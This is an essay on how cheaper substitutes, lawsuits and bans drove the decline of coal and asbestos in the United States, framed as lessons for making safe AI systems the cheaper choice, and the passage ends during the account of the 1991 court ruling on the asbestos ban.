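# Cheaper substitutes and regulation in the decline of harmful technologies, and what they imply for safe AI

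## How price, liability and law each lead people to give up a harmful technology

A harmful technology is a product or process that injures people other than those who choose to use it. Several have lost most of their markets, for different reasons. Cheaper natural gas took much of coal's business. Lawsuits made asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral fibre, expensive to sell. Governments forced a move away from leaded petrol and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators). *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) points out that the alternatives still cost more at the time. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar choice: whether to wait for safe systems to become the cheaper ones, work to make them cheaper, or require them by law. In most of the historical cases, price, liability and law all acted at once, so learning from these cases requires a way to tell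 the three effects apart.

A harmful product can be the cheapest one on offer even when nobody has made a mistake. A factory owner pays for labour and steel, and so has a reason to use no more of either than the work requires. The owner pays nothing for smoke from the chimney, however much it harms the neighbours. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) use this example in *A Tale of Two Market Failures* to explain an externality, an effect of some activity that falls on people who do not control it. They describe two general policy responses, which are to make the polluter pay for the damage or to limit the pollution.

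### The switching condition

The adopter's cost is what the firm or person choosing a technology pays, leaving out harm that falls on others. An adopter who attends only to that cost will switch when the substitute's unit cost, plus the conversion cost per unit, minus any subsidy, is below the harmful product's unit cost plus any tax or permit price plus expected liability. In symbols:

S + K − G < H + T + L

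For the same amount of service,

- S is the unit cost of the substitute;
- K is the conversion cost per unit, where conversion cost means the one-time cost of changing equipment, designs or training in order to use the substitute;
- G is the subsidy per unit, if there is one;
- H is the unit cost of the harmful product;
- T is the tax on each unit of it, or the price of the permit that the adopter must buy to use it;
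- L is expected liability per unit: the chance that a unit does harm, times the chance that the adopter then has to pay, times the payment.

A substitute reaches cost parity when it costs the adopter no more than the harmful technology for the same service.

K varies more between adopters than the other terms do. If retooling a production line costs 200,000 and the line will make 100,000 units before it wears out, K is 2 (ignoring interest). A workshop that spends the same sum and makes only 20,000 units has a K of 10. A substitute can therefore be past parity for a large manufacturer but far from it for a small one, which is one reason a harmful product can stay in use after most users have given it up.

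The inequality has no term for the harm itself. The harm affects the adopter's choice only to the extent that a tax adds it to T or a court adds it to L.

### A worked example

Suppose a harmful product costs 10 per unit and a substitute costs 12, plus 2 per unit to convert. A user who would pay 14 to switch keeps using the harmful product. Now suppose each unit of that product has a one in a hundred chance of doing 600 worth of damage to a stranger. The expected harm is 6 per unit, which brings the product's full cost to 16. Society would be better off with the substitute at 14, but the user still saves 4 per unit by not switching.

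| What changes | Substitute side | Harmful side | Does the adopter switch? | Who bears the cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 10 | No | Strangers bear the harm |
| Research cuts S from 12 to 7 | 9 | 10 | Yes | Whoever funded the research |
| Subsidy of 5 | 9 | 10 | Yes | Taxpayers |
| Tax of 6 | 14 | 16 | Yes | The adopter and its customers |
| Liability, every victim collects | 14 | 16 | Yes | The adopter and its customers |
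| Liability, half of victims collect | 14 | 13 | No | The adopter and half the victims |
| Ban | 14 | Not lawfully available | Yes, or goes without | The adopter and its customers |

Research can either bring the substitute's own cost below 8 or produce a substitute that runs in the existing equipment, so that K is zero and any cost below 10 is low enough. Private firms do too little of this research. A firm that develops a cleaner process cannot keep rivals from learning from it, and there is little demand for the process if nobody charges for the pollution. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that markets underprovide pollution-reducing technology for both reasons. They therefore favour public money for research, but they warn that technology policy is costly when governments use it in place of a policy on the pollution itself.

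A subsidy gets the same adopter to switch faster, but Jaffe and colleagues describe two drawbacks. Some of the money goes to buyers who would have chosen the substitute anyway. The subsidy also leaves the price of the harmful product unchanged, so the workshop with a conversion cost of 10, which would still pay 17 to switch and only 10 to stay, has no reason to use less of it.

The tax does affect that workshop. The owner will keep using the harmful product, which costs 16 with the tax against 22 for the substitute, but now has a reason to waste less of it. Many economists regard this as a merit, because if the true harm is 6, forcing the workshop to convert would cost 12 to prevent a harm of 6. Their argument depends on how accurate the estimate of harm is, and on whether a payment to the treasury is an acceptable response to an injury.

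At best, liability works like a tax collected by the courts. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows how it can cost the adopter money even when no accident has happened. If insurers can observe how careful a firm is, they charge a premium equal to the expected harm, and the firm weighs that premium against the cost of precautions. But in the example, L exceeds 4 only if victims recover their losses in more than two cases out of three, and actual recovery can fall short of that for several reasons. Courts mostly apply a negligence rule, under which a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it still does. Where the cause of an illness is uncertain, the traditional test holds a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not responsible, so a firm whose product accounts for 30 percent of the cases of a disease may never pay for any of them.

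Liability also deters too little when a firm cannot pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell (2005) gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, and the firm could pay a tax of that amount. But it can lose at most $100,000 in court, so its expected liability is only $1,000, a tenth of the incentive it should have. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists inability to pay as one of four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and rules, along with who knows more about the risk, the chance that victims never sue, and administrative cost. On that analysis, serious hazards to health and the environment usually call for direct regulation.

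Unlike everything above it in the table, a ban leaves the gap of 4 in place but forbids the cheaper option, so the adopter pays 14 or does without. A ban is one form of mandate, meaning a legal limit, standard or ban that applies whether or not compliance is the cheaper choice. Jaffe and colleagues describe regulation as able to force a technology's spread "if only by removing less expensive and less environmentally beneficial competing technologies". Because the harmful technology is still cheaper, adopters still have a reason to cheat, and a ban that nobody enforces doesn't change their choice. Adopters that have already retooled are less likely to go back if the ban is repealed, because they can't recover the money they spent. They would then compare 12 for the substitute with 10 for the harmful technology plus the cost of retooling again. If that cost is also 2 per unit, they gain nothing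 by going back.

Economists disagree about how readily governments should ban harmful technologies. Gans models two rival versions of a new technology, either of which may prove harmful, where people can discover the harm only by using them. He compares a ban on use, a ban on research, a tax and after-the-fact liability. Liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as the ban on use, and the ban on research comes last. Liability ranks first because firms that expect to pay for damage take suspected harm into account, whereas the regulator in the model can tax only harm that has already been discovered. A ban also rules out an improved version of the harmful technology that might be worth having despite the harm. This argument assumes that the benefits of a sufficiently improved version would outweigh the harm, and Gans accepts that the case for prohibition grows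 stronger if the harm is larger than that. He also grants that assuming a working liability regime is optimistic.

People may not switch even when the inequality holds. The United States Department of Energy sends university engineers to small and medium-sized companies to recommend energy-saving projects that look worthwhile on paper, and the companies carry out about half of them. Some of the rest probably have costs that the engineers missed. In other settings, one person chooses the equipment and another pays to run it, as when a landlord buys the boiler and the tenant pays for the fuel. It is therefore safer to read the condition as describing the pressure on adopters than as predicting when they will switch.

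### Telling what caused a decline

Saying that a law or a price ended a harmful technology implies a claim about what would have happened without it, and the order of events can't settle that claim. Suppose the cost of the substitute for the invented product falls from 12 to 7 over eight years, most users switch during that time, and a ban takes effect in the tenth year. Chemists working on something else may have happened to find a cheaper process, in which case the ban came after the users had left and changed almost nothing. Or the legislature may have announced the ban in the first year, and firms paid for the research because they expected a guaranteed market. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning research and invention prompted by a rise, or an expected rise, in the cost of using something. In that case, there would have been no cheap substitute without the law. The figures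 for prices and sales would be the same in both cases.

To separate the effects of price, liability and law, it helps to know when research on the substitute began and who paid for it, what happened in countries that passed no law against the technology, and whether users exempt from the law switched anyway.

In *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that the costs of an externality usually subside only once an invention makes the socially better choice cheap or privately attractive. The essay lists many examples, from vaccines to synthetic fertiliser, and concedes one clear counterexample. The list is suggestive, but Tabarrok picked the cases, and one reader fairly asked in the comments what justified the word "most". Another reader objected to the inclusion of solar power because panels became cheap after decades of government-funded research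 and subsidies. If that is right, the technology that solved the problem was funded through coordination, so the two explanations are compatible.

The shift to pasteurised milk also had causes other than price. Steinhardt (2026), in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, credits cheap pasteurisation with making safe milk the default. In the same account, subsidised milk depots first showed that there was a market, commercial investment then drove the cost down, and mandatory standards have since greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks.

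Four questions, put to every case, keep the parts of such a story separate.

1. Was the substitute cheaper for adopters before any rule? The comparison has to include conversion cost, and "any rule" has to include rules that a government had announced but not yet enforced.
2. Who paid to make it cheap? The money may have come from firms seeking profit, from taxpayers, from early buyers who accepted a high price, or from firms that saw a mandate on its way.
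3. Did use of the harmful technology fall in absolute terms? In a growing market a substitute can take a larger share every year while the harmful product sells as much as ever.
4. What ended the residual uses? A residual use is one in which the harmful technology persists after most of its market has gone, often because conversion is unusually expensive there, and whatever persuaded the majority may have no effect on it.

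These cases will help to judge the proposal to make safe AI systems, and the means of checking their safety, so cheap that developers and buyers choose them without a mandate. Steinhardt defends a version centred on cheaper measurement and oversight, which he expects both to change what companies do voluntarily and to make regulation workable.

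## Coal in the United States: cases where relative price did most of the work

American coal production fell 37 percent, from 1,172 million short tons in 2008 to 739 million in 2016. Power stations burn most of that coal, and the smoke harms people downwind. Over the same period, the price power companies paid for natural gas fell by about two thirds. Several federal limits on air pollution also took effect, and the coal industry's defenders blamed this "war on coal" for the decline. Cheap gas and tighter rules both gave power companies a reason to burn less coal.

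Several teams of economists have tried to measure the two effects. All of them find a large amount of displacement, meaning that the substitute reduced use of the harmful technology rather than just growing alongside it. Economists have studied an older case almost as closely, in which power stations cut their sulphur dioxide emissions between 1985 and 1993, largely by switching to a kind of coal that had become cheaper to transport.

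### How cheaper gas displaced coal, 2008 to 2016

Switching from coal to gas takes no new equipment where both kinds of plant already exist, so the conversion cost, K in the switching condition, is close to zero. Grid operators generally call first on the plants that are cheapest to run, and they call on gas plants earlier when the gas price falls. If gas stays cheap for long enough, owners also close coal plants, which is much harder to undo.

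Pipelines and the location of new gas fields made gas cheaper in some states than in others, and most of the air-pollution rules covered only part of the country. Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock (2018), in *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors*, used those differences to separate the effects of price from those of law. They used monthly figures for each state from 2002 to 2016 to estimate how coal's share of electricity changed with the price of coal relative to gas, with the start of each rule, and with state laws requiring power companies to use renewable energy. They allowed each state its own seasonal pattern, so that a normal winter peak in Montana would not be mistaken for an effect of price. Most of the response to a price change came within a few months. As a check, they repeated the estimate using only the part of the price change predicted by a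 state's nearness to shale gas, and found coal use slightly more sensitive to price.

This method could not measure the effect of the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, a federal limit on poisons such as mercury and arsenic, because the limit applied to every state at once, from March 2015. Coglianese and colleagues instead used the forms on which plant owners report planned closures each February. Owners filing in February 2011 had not seen the rule, which the Environmental Protection Agency proposed that March. By the following February they had the final version. Between the two filings, owners added 7.2 gigawatts of coal capacity to the closures planned for 2015. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large power station.) Forecasts of gas prices had also dropped during the year, and Coglianese and colleagues estimated that this alone would have led to 2.0 gigawatts of the added closures.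 They attributed the other 5.2 gigawatts, equivalent to 6.4 million tons of coal a year, to the rule.

The analysis also accounted for exports, steelmaking and changes in electricity demand. The fall in the price of gas relative to coal explained 397 million tons of the 433-million-ton decline, or 92 percent. Environmental rules explained 28 million tons, or 6 percent, and state renewable energy laws explained 9 million, or 2 percent.

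The yearly estimates behind that result, in millions of short tons, are less tidy. (Smaller items are left out.)

| Change since 2008 | 2009 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total coal production | −97 | −155 | −172 | −433 |
| Due to price relative to gas | −166 | −331 | −190 | −397 |
| Due to air-pollution rules | +13 | +12 | +13 | −28 |
| Due to electricity demand | −44 | −26 | −13 | −32 |
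| Industrial use and other | +23 | +24 | −2 | −65 |
| Unexplained change in power station use | +84 | +122 | −4 | +85 |

In 2012 the estimated effect of price was more than twice the whole decline, because exports had grown and power stations burned more coal than the model predicted. The share explained by price also depends on the starting year. If we subtract the 2009 column from the 2016 column, the decline is 336 million tons, of which price explains 231 million, or 69 percent, and the rules explain 12 percent. The price of gas still explains far more than the rules do, but the 92 percent figure applies to only one pair of years. Its published margin of error, 2.5 percentage points, covers only the sampling error in the comparison between states. The unexplained amount for 2016 is three times as large as the estimated effect of all the rules combined.

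The positive figures for the rules before 2015 cannot correctly describe the effect of pollution limits. They come mainly from one statistically insignificant estimate for a rule that began in 2009. When Coglianese and colleagues set that estimate to zero, the rules' share of the decline since 2008 rose to 8 percent and price's share fell to 90 percent.

Owners can also respond to a rule before it exists. Congress ordered a study of toxic emissions from power stations in 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency decided in 2000 that it should regulate them. An owner who decided in 2009 to close an old plant because a mercury limit was clearly coming would already have listed the closure by February 2011, so the comparison of forms would not attribute it to the rule. The estimate of 5.2 gigawatts is also imprecise, with a standard error of 3.4. A later rule on carbon dioxide, the Clean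 Power Plan, never took effect because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. Any reduction in coal use in anticipation of that rule would be counted in the unexplained item. These gaps probably make the 6 percent attributed to the rules too low, but there would have to be a great deal of unmeasured anticipation for the rules to have had as large an effect as gas.

### Wind, weak demand and the order of causes

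Houser, Bordoff and Marsters (2017) attribute a smaller share of coal's decline to gas, partly because they compared coal use with what the government had forecast in 2006, before the recession. They credited cheap gas with 49 percent of the shortfall, weaker demand than expected with 26 percent, and renewable energy with 18 percent. Electricity demand was roughly flat between 2008 and 2016, so it explains little of the change in coal use between those two years. It explains more of the shortfall against the forecast, which assumed that demand would grow steadily.

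Shipman's *Natural gas prices, not 'war on coal,' were key to coal power* (2018) describes a study by Harrison Fell and Daniel Kaffine of how gas prices and wind power together affected coal plants. Using daily data from four power regions covering parts of more than 20 states, they estimated how much coal plants would have run in 2008 with the gas prices and wind power of 2013. The estimate was close to how much the plants actually ran in 2013. Gas prices alone explained between 25 and 100 percent of the fall, depending on the region, and gas prices and wind together explained between 68 and 135 percent. (A figure above 100 means that the model predicts a bigger fall than occurred.) The two causes are hard to separate because wind turbines have no fuel cost and displace whichever plant is next in line to be switched off. That is often a gas plant when gas is expensive, and more likely a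 coal plant when gas is cheap. The daily data show how much existing plants ran but largely miss closures.

*The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation* (Linn and McCormack, 2019) examines why coal plants closed. Linn and McCormack built a computer model of 3,500 generating units in the eastern United States, including decisions to build and retire them, and compared actual conditions in 2015 with those forecast in 2005. Gas was 30 percent cheaper than forecast, electricity consumption was 20 percent lower, and wind generation was ten times higher. Together, these differences explained 80 percent of coal plant retirements between 2005 and 2015 and cut coal plants' profits by 89 percent. After accounting for them, Linn and McCormack found that neither the mercury rule nor the caps on nitrogen oxides (gases that help to form smog) had much effect on profits or closures.

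The order in which an economist accounts for different causes can affect how much credit each one gets. Suppose a plant earns $10 million a year, cheap gas would take away $15 million, and a new rule would cost $12 million. Either one is enough to close the plant. If the economist puts gas into the model first, gas gets all the credit for the closure, and if the rule goes in first, the rule gets it all. Coglianese and colleagues tried different orders and found a negligible difference in their totals. However, their method estimates coal's share of generation, and the order could matter more for an all-or-nothing decision such as closing a plant.

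Linn and McCormack also found that the three surprises cut the cost of complying with the nitrogen oxide caps from about $2.9 billion a year to $0.4 billion, because a coal fleet that runs less has less pollution to remove. The rules still limited emissions, even though cheap gas made the limit easy to meet, so their small effect doesn't prove they were pointless. Linn and McCormack note that the surprises were not purely a matter of markets, because subsidies helped wind power to grow.

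### Low-sulphur coal and the railways, 1985 to 1993

Sulphur dioxide from coal causes acid rain and forms fine particles that people breathe in. In 1990 Congress passed Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments, which capped power stations' emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about 10 million below the 1980 level. Each plant received one tradable allowance for every ton it could emit. The programme began in 1995 with the 110 dirtiest plants and expanded to most others in 2000. Some analysts had expected an allowance to cost $750, but the average price at the March 1996 auction was about $68.

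Ellerman and Montero (1996), in *Why Are Allowance Prices So Low?*, attributed the low prices partly to a fall in emissions between 1985 and 1993, before the programme began. They found that this fall was largely unrelated to the new law. The main cause was a steep drop in what railways charged to carry low-sulphur coal from the West to Midwestern power stations that had been burning higher-sulphur coal. This left less sulphur to remove by the time the cap applied, which reduced demand for allowances. They reached the same conclusion in the version published two years later, *The declining trend in sulfur dioxide emissions*.

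The western coal comes mostly from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, and transport can make up as much as 80 percent of its delivered price. Gerking and Hamilton's *What Explains the Increased Utilization of Powder River Basin Coal* uses records for 353 rail routes from 1988 to 1999. After inflation, the average freight charge fell by 36 percent, from about 2 cents to 1.3 cents for each ton carried one mile. For a typical haul of 1,000 miles, the charge fell from roughly $20 a ton to $13. The price at the mine also fell, from $13.97 a ton in 1985 to $5.38 in 2000. A 1 percent cut in the freight rate went with an increase of almost 4 percent in the amount of coal bought.

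*A New Standard of Performance* (Burtraw and Swift, 1996) argued that the law deserved more of the credit. After Congress passed it, railways laid second and third tracks, bought more powerful locomotives and lighter aluminium wagons, and found faster ways to unload. Burtraw and Swift cite an estimate of $2 billion in coal-related rail investment associated with Title IV by mid-1995, along with $6 billion to develop low-sulphur coal fields. They also describe how trading lowered the cost of conversion. Engineers had thought that western coal would perform badly in boilers designed for eastern coal, but trading gave owners a reason to experiment with blends. The blends worked better than expected, which saved many plants an expensive refit.

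An investment "associated with" a law might have happened without it, and Burtraw and Swift accept that some of the fall in emissions would have come anyway. The timing offers some support to both sides. Ellerman and Montero's period starts five years before the law, but members of Congress introduced more than 70 acid rain bills during the 1980s, so a railway planning new track in 1987 could reasonably have expected some kind of limit on emissions. In Gerking and Hamilton's estimates, the railways' cost of moving coal along a given route did not fall measurably below its 1988 level until 1991, the year after the law passed. This is roughly consistent with Burtraw and Swift's argument, but also with the possibility that the railways improved for other reasons and the gains happened to arrive then.

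The prices railways charged different customers show that the 1990 law changed demand for low-sulphur coal. Only two railways carried coal out of the basin, so they faced little competition and could charge the plants covered by the law more if it made the coal more valuable to those plants. Busse and Keohane (2007), in *Market Effects of Environmental Regulation*, compared the first group of plants covered by the law with other plants, before and after the allowance market opened. Delivered prices, adjusted for the cost of the coal and its transport, rose at the regulated plants within about 1,000 miles of the basin and fell at those further away, which indicates that the railways kept some of the coal's added value.

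Gerking and Hamilton dispute this. They used freight rates instead of delivered prices, allowed for differences between individual routes, and found that regulated plants paid no more than others and bought no more western coal. This is weaker evidence against the law's influence than it seems, because in their own model freight rates would be equal even if the law had a large effect. A railway with market power sets its price to distant customers just low enough to compete with high-sulphur coal, so a law that makes high-sulphur coal more expensive raises the freight rate for every distant plant, regulated or not. On other grounds, they conclude that environmental policy helped to extend the market for western coal, but less than falling mine prices and rail costs did.

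This dispute complicates the switching condition, because a supplier with few rivals can set S, the substitute's price, partly according to the price of the harmful product. Gerking and Hamilton found that on routes longer than 550 miles, about 90 percent of the total, a fall in a railway's costs had no effect on its charges. Making a substitute cheaper to produce does not help adopters much if the producer keeps the saving. A tax or permit price on the harmful product can be similarly ineffective, because it lets the substitute's producer charge more.

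The design of the 1990 law also mattered. Since 1978 a federal standard had required new coal plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulphur from their smoke, so they had to fit scrubbers, machines that clean the exhaust gas, even if their coal contained little sulphur. Some early proposals for the 1990 law would have required scrubbers on the 50 largest emitters, at an estimated $7 billion a year. Burtraw and Swift put the cost of the cap at $2.5 billion a year, or $1.4 billion if power companies traded more actively, mainly because it let owners meet the limit with western coal. If the law had required scrubbers, owners would have had little reason to switch to this cheap substitute.

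### A price advantage with no connection to the harm

Lower prices for the substitutes caused most of the change in both cases, but nobody had lowered them to protect people from the smoke. Gas became cheap because drillers learned to extract it from shale by fracking, or cracking the rock with fluid under high pressure. Railways and western mines cut their costs to win customers. A government facing a different harmful technology could not have counted on a similar fall in price.

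The price of gas also leaves out the harm gas does. Carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations fell by 718 million metric tons a year between 2008 and 2016, but higher emissions from gas plants offset part of that, and the power sector's total fell by 23 percent. Gas wells and pipelines also leak methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Coglianese and colleagues point out that suspending a federal rule on wasted methane could make gas even cheaper relative to coal. Gas would then gain market share because its producers had been excused from controlling their pollution. Gas still does less damage to health than the coal it replaced, but buyers who chose it on price would have chosen it even if it did more.

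### When gas became more expensive

Existing plants can change places in the dispatch order within months, so coal can regain its share of generation as quickly as it lost it. Coal use recovered when gas prices rose in 2012 and 2013, and again in 2025. The average benchmark gas price in 2025 was $3.52 per million British thermal units, 56 percent higher than in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. wholesale day-ahead electricity prices rose in 2025* (2026). In the 48 contiguous states, gas generation fell by 53 billion kilowatt-hours from the year before, while coal generation rose by 76 billion, or 11 percent.

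Growing demand added to the effect. Total generation rose by 93 billion kilowatt-hours, and in its later review of emissions the agency cited a hot summer, data centres and factories, Utility Dive reported. Coal's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 78 million metric tons. In the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, coal plants supplied 49 billion kilowatt-hours more and solar plants 24 billion more. In Texas, by contrast, new solar generation covered almost all of the growth in demand. Solar power had become cheap in a different way, with far more public funding.

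Coal consumption is now falling again. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in November, gives these figures:

| Year | US coal consumption, million short tons |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 411 |
| 2025 | 451 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 419 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 398 |

The agency attributes the decline in 2026 to new wind and solar capacity and to a 9 percent drop in the price power stations paid for gas in the middle of the year. Coal consumption is falling even though electricity generation is on track for a record. Coal exports are expected to rise by 11 percent, which would replace part of the lost domestic sales.

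The 40-million-ton rise in consumption in 2025 was small compared with the earlier fall in annual production, which dropped by 659 million tons between 2008 and 2024. Most of the plants that closed in those years will not reopen, whatever happens to the price of gas. Coglianese and colleagues had expected coal use to level off after 2016 unless gas or renewable energy became much cheaper or Congress passed a major climate law. Production fell by another 226 million tons by 2024. They had written that the main threat to their forecast was cheaper wind and solar power. An existing coal plant is hard to undercut because its owner has already paid for it, so a new wind farm has to compete with little more than the cost of the plant's fuel.

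Closures are therefore the most durable part of the decline, and federal policy now aims to prevent them. At the start of 2025, owners planned to retire 8.5 gigawatts of coal capacity that year, but they retired only 2.6, the least since 2010, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026). The Department of Energy had used emergency powers to order plants with about 3.2 gigawatts to stay available, and owners of another 2.2 gigawatts chose to postpone closure. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) lists other measures that favour coal, including the repeal of greenhouse gas rules, money for new and refitted coal plants, and an early end to tax credits for wind and solar. The repeals show that a displacement achieved by law can also be undone.

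The emergency orders have lasted longer than emergencies usually do. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 3–0 that the department had exceeded its authority in keeping the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan open, the policy's first defeat (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The department issued a seventh order for the plant in November. The plant's owner, which had planned to close it in 2025, says it has spent more than $300 million keeping it open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

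The U.S. Department of Energy defends keeping coal plants open on the grounds of grid reliability. Its *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026), which announced an order for a unit in Orlando on 30 November, notes that the unit supplied 66,230 megawatt-hours in one week around a winter storm. The fuel price does not fully reflect the value of that service. The same announcement credits the administration with saving more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity from going offline in 2025. That is twice what owners had planned to retire that year, so the figure must include closures planned for later years or plants that were not about to close.

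Ordering a coal plant to stay available does not make its coal cheaper to burn. With such orders in force, power stations used less coal than a year earlier in eight of the first ten months of 2026. But a plant that the government has kept open can burn more coal when gas prices next rise, which it could not do if it had closed.

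## Asbestos: how lawsuits raised its cost, and why the last users waited for a ban

The American market for asbestos disappeared even though the mineral stayed cheap. Asbestos resists fire, wear and corrosion, and for most of the twentieth century manufacturers put it into floor tiles, water pipes, brakes and boiler insulation. People who breathed the dust developed asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) or cancer, including mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest, usually decades later. Asbestos use declined largely because selling it and working with it became more expensive, whereas coal use declined because a competing fuel fell in price.

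The figures below are for raw fibre and exclude asbestos in imported products. Most come from the US Geological Survey's summary for 2026 (Flanagan, *Asbestos*) and a fuller yearbook chapter (Flanagan, 2021, *Asbestos*). The 1980 and 1989 figures are rounded from the Survey's older historical series.

| Year | US consumption, metric tons | Share of the 1973 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 660,000 | 82% |
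| 1973 | 803,000 | 100% |
| 1980 | about 359,000 | 45% |
| 1989 | about 55,000 | 7% |
| 2000 | 14,600 | 2% |
| 2018 | about 500 | less than 0.1% |
| 2025 | 50 | less than 0.01% |

Consumption has been 500 tons or less every year since 2018. The recent figures are five-year averages, because the remaining users stockpile fibre and imports fluctuate from year to year.

About 93 percent of the fall in asbestos consumption came before July 1989, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products. Some of that fall may have been in anticipation of the ban. The agency announced in October 1979 that it was considering restrictions, and proposed a ban in January 1986 (EPA, *Asbestos*, 1989). But consumption fell by more than half between 1973 and 1980, before the agency had gone beyond its first announcement.

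### What a ton of asbestos cost in court

*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) dates modern asbestos litigation to *Borel v. Fibreboard*, decided by a federal appeals court in New Orleans in 1973. Clarence Borel had installed insulation for more than thirty years, and the court held its makers liable for failing to warn him. Workers' compensation generally gives workers fixed payments in place of the right to sue their employer, so they sued the companies that had supplied the products. Borel had worked with several firms' insulation and could not show whose dust had made him ill. The court let the jury hold each firm liable for the whole injury, which avoided the problem of uncertain causes that Shavell describes.

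By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States, and defendants and insurers had spent roughly $70 billion on them, including legal fees, according to the RAND Corporation's *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll and colleagues, 2005). USGS's *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (2006) estimates that the country had used about 31.5 million tons of asbestos since 1900, so the claims cost about $2,200 per ton used. This average is crude because it mixes dollars of different years and leaves out claims after 2002, but it is still more than the $1,670 a ton that importers paid for the fibre in 2018.

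Even a producer who foresaw that bill in 1965 would have had only a weak reason to act on it. At an interest rate of 7 percent, a payment of $2,200 due in thirty years has a present value of about $290. The long delay between exposure and illness therefore reduces expected liability, just as a victim's failure to sue does.

A company owed the same damages for insulation it sold in 1955 whether or not it was still selling insulation in 1985. In the switching condition, L covers only the liability a firm expects from the next unit it sells, so the $70 billion did not in itself make new asbestos products more expensive. But manufacturers learned from the verdicts how large L could be on anything they kept selling.

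Insurance eventually turned that distant cost into a current one. An insurer covering this year's sales has to charge now for claims that may arrive in thirty years, if it foresees them. For decades insurers did not foresee the asbestos claims, so manufacturers got little warning from their premiums. In the mid-1980s insurers began to exclude asbestos from general liability policies, which left any company still selling it to bear the whole risk.

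Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims it expected. Large manufacturers with many other products could see that a minor line of asbestos gaskets might put the rest of the company at risk, and they could drop the line at little cost.

### Workplace limits and the first product bans

Workplace rules were also raising the cost of using asbestos in the same years. In 1986 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the permitted concentration of fibres in workplace air from 2 per cubic centimetre to 0.2. To meet the limit, factories had to pay for ventilation, enclosed machinery and air sampling immediately, whether or not any worker later fell ill or sued. These costs fell on employers whose staff handled the fibre, rather than on their suppliers, who were the main targets of the lawsuits.

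Product bans began in 1973, when EPA prohibited most spraying of asbestos insulation onto buildings, but the early bans covered little of American asbestos use. In 1972, insulation of every kind made up 6 percent of that use, while flooring and cement pipe made up 58 percent. No federal ban covered asbestos tile or pipe until the 1989 rule.

| Use | Share of US use in 1972 | Main substitutes | Deadline to stop manufacture in the 1989 rule |
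|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl flooring | 31% | Vinyl with other fillers | August 1990 |
| Cement pipe | 27% | Plastic and iron pipe | August 1996 |
| Roofing | 10% | Glass and cellulose fibre | 1990 for felt, 1996 for coatings |
| Packings and gaskets | 9% | Aramid (a strong synthetic fibre), PTFE (the plastic sold as Teflon) | August 1993 for most |
| Brakes and clutches | 8% | Steel, glass and aramid fibre | 1993 for most new-vehicle parts, 1996 for replacements |
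| Insulation | 6% | Calcium silicate, glass fibre | Mostly under earlier rules |

Good figures for the relative cost of these substitutes are scarce. The best is for car brakes, where EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) estimates that a non-asbestos brake costs about $5 more than an asbestos one. By then the country may still have been importing only about 1,800 sets of asbestos brakes or linings a year, 0.002 percent of the replacement market. For some gaskets and for the brake blocks on oil rigs, EPA reports that asbestos-free versions need replacing more often. In these uses, at least, the substitutes had not reached cost parity, counting only price and durability. Buyers gave up asbestos anyway, because saving $5 on a brake is small compared with the risk of a lawsuit or the expense of controlling dust in a repair shop.

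### The ban that a court threw out

The 1989 rule was meant to end nearly all remaining uses in three stages, in 1990, 1993 and 1996. EPA estimated that it would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. That is about $2 million to $5 million per life saved on average, but far more for some products.

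Manufacturers challenged the rule in the same New Orleans court that had decided Borel's case. Smith (1991) wrote the court's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, which sent the rule back to EPA. The agency had issued it under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required "substantial evidence" for a ban. Smith found that EPA had not met that standard, partly because it disclosed how it estimated exposure to some products only after the public hearings closed. The court also held that EPA had not properly considered measures milder than a ban, or the dangers of the substitutes. Plastic pipe, for example, is made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. Replacing one harmful technology with another that proves harmful in a different way is called regrettable substitution.

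*Appeals Court Strikes Down Major Parts of Federal Asbestos Ban* (Leary, 1991) reported on the day of the ruling that the bans already in effect would stand and that the 1993 and 1996 stages would go back to the agency. The court later clarified its order, leaving the ban in place only for new uses and for a few products, such as corrugated paper, that nobody was making when EPA issued the rule. According to Rothschild (2024), EPA did not try again for decades to use this law to ban a chemical already on the market.

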